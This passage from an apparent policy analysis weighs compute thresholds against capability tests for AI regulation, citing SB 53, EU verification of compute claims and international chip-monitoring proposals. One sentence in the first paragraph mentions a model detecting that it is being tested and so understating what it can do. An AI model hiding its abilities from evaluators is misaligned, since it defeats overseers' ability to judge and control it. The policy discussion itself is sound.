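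Compute thresholds have practical advantages over capability tests. A developer can estimate compute before training ends, so its duties can begin before there is a model to test. A compute threshold also spares university groups and small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless. And a developer would have to falsify its records to hide a large training run, while a capability test can understate what a model can do if the testers prompt it poorly or the model detects that it is being tested.

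Compute is still a poor way to rank models near a threshold. The July 2026 release of V4 Flash beat the V4 Pro preview on agentic benchmarks with about a quarter of the pretraining compute. A compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, unless Flash's post-training used an enormous amount of compute. Lowering the threshold enough to cover every model like Flash would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. The revenue test in SB 53 limits the resulting burden on small developers, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model.

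All of these rules also depend on developers' own figures. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute. With a 30% margin of error and a long list of exclusions, an honest provider and an evasive one could report the same total even if they used quite different amounts of compute.

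Anthropic's disclosure may matter even more for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, which argued that countries could safely publish algorithmic advances because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more clusters are large enough, and some may already be outside any plausible monitoring scheme. But developers also need chips for the experiments behind each model, and McCandlish still considers compute an essential input to AI research. Monitoring a company's total computing capacity could therefore remain useful after limits on single training runs stop working.
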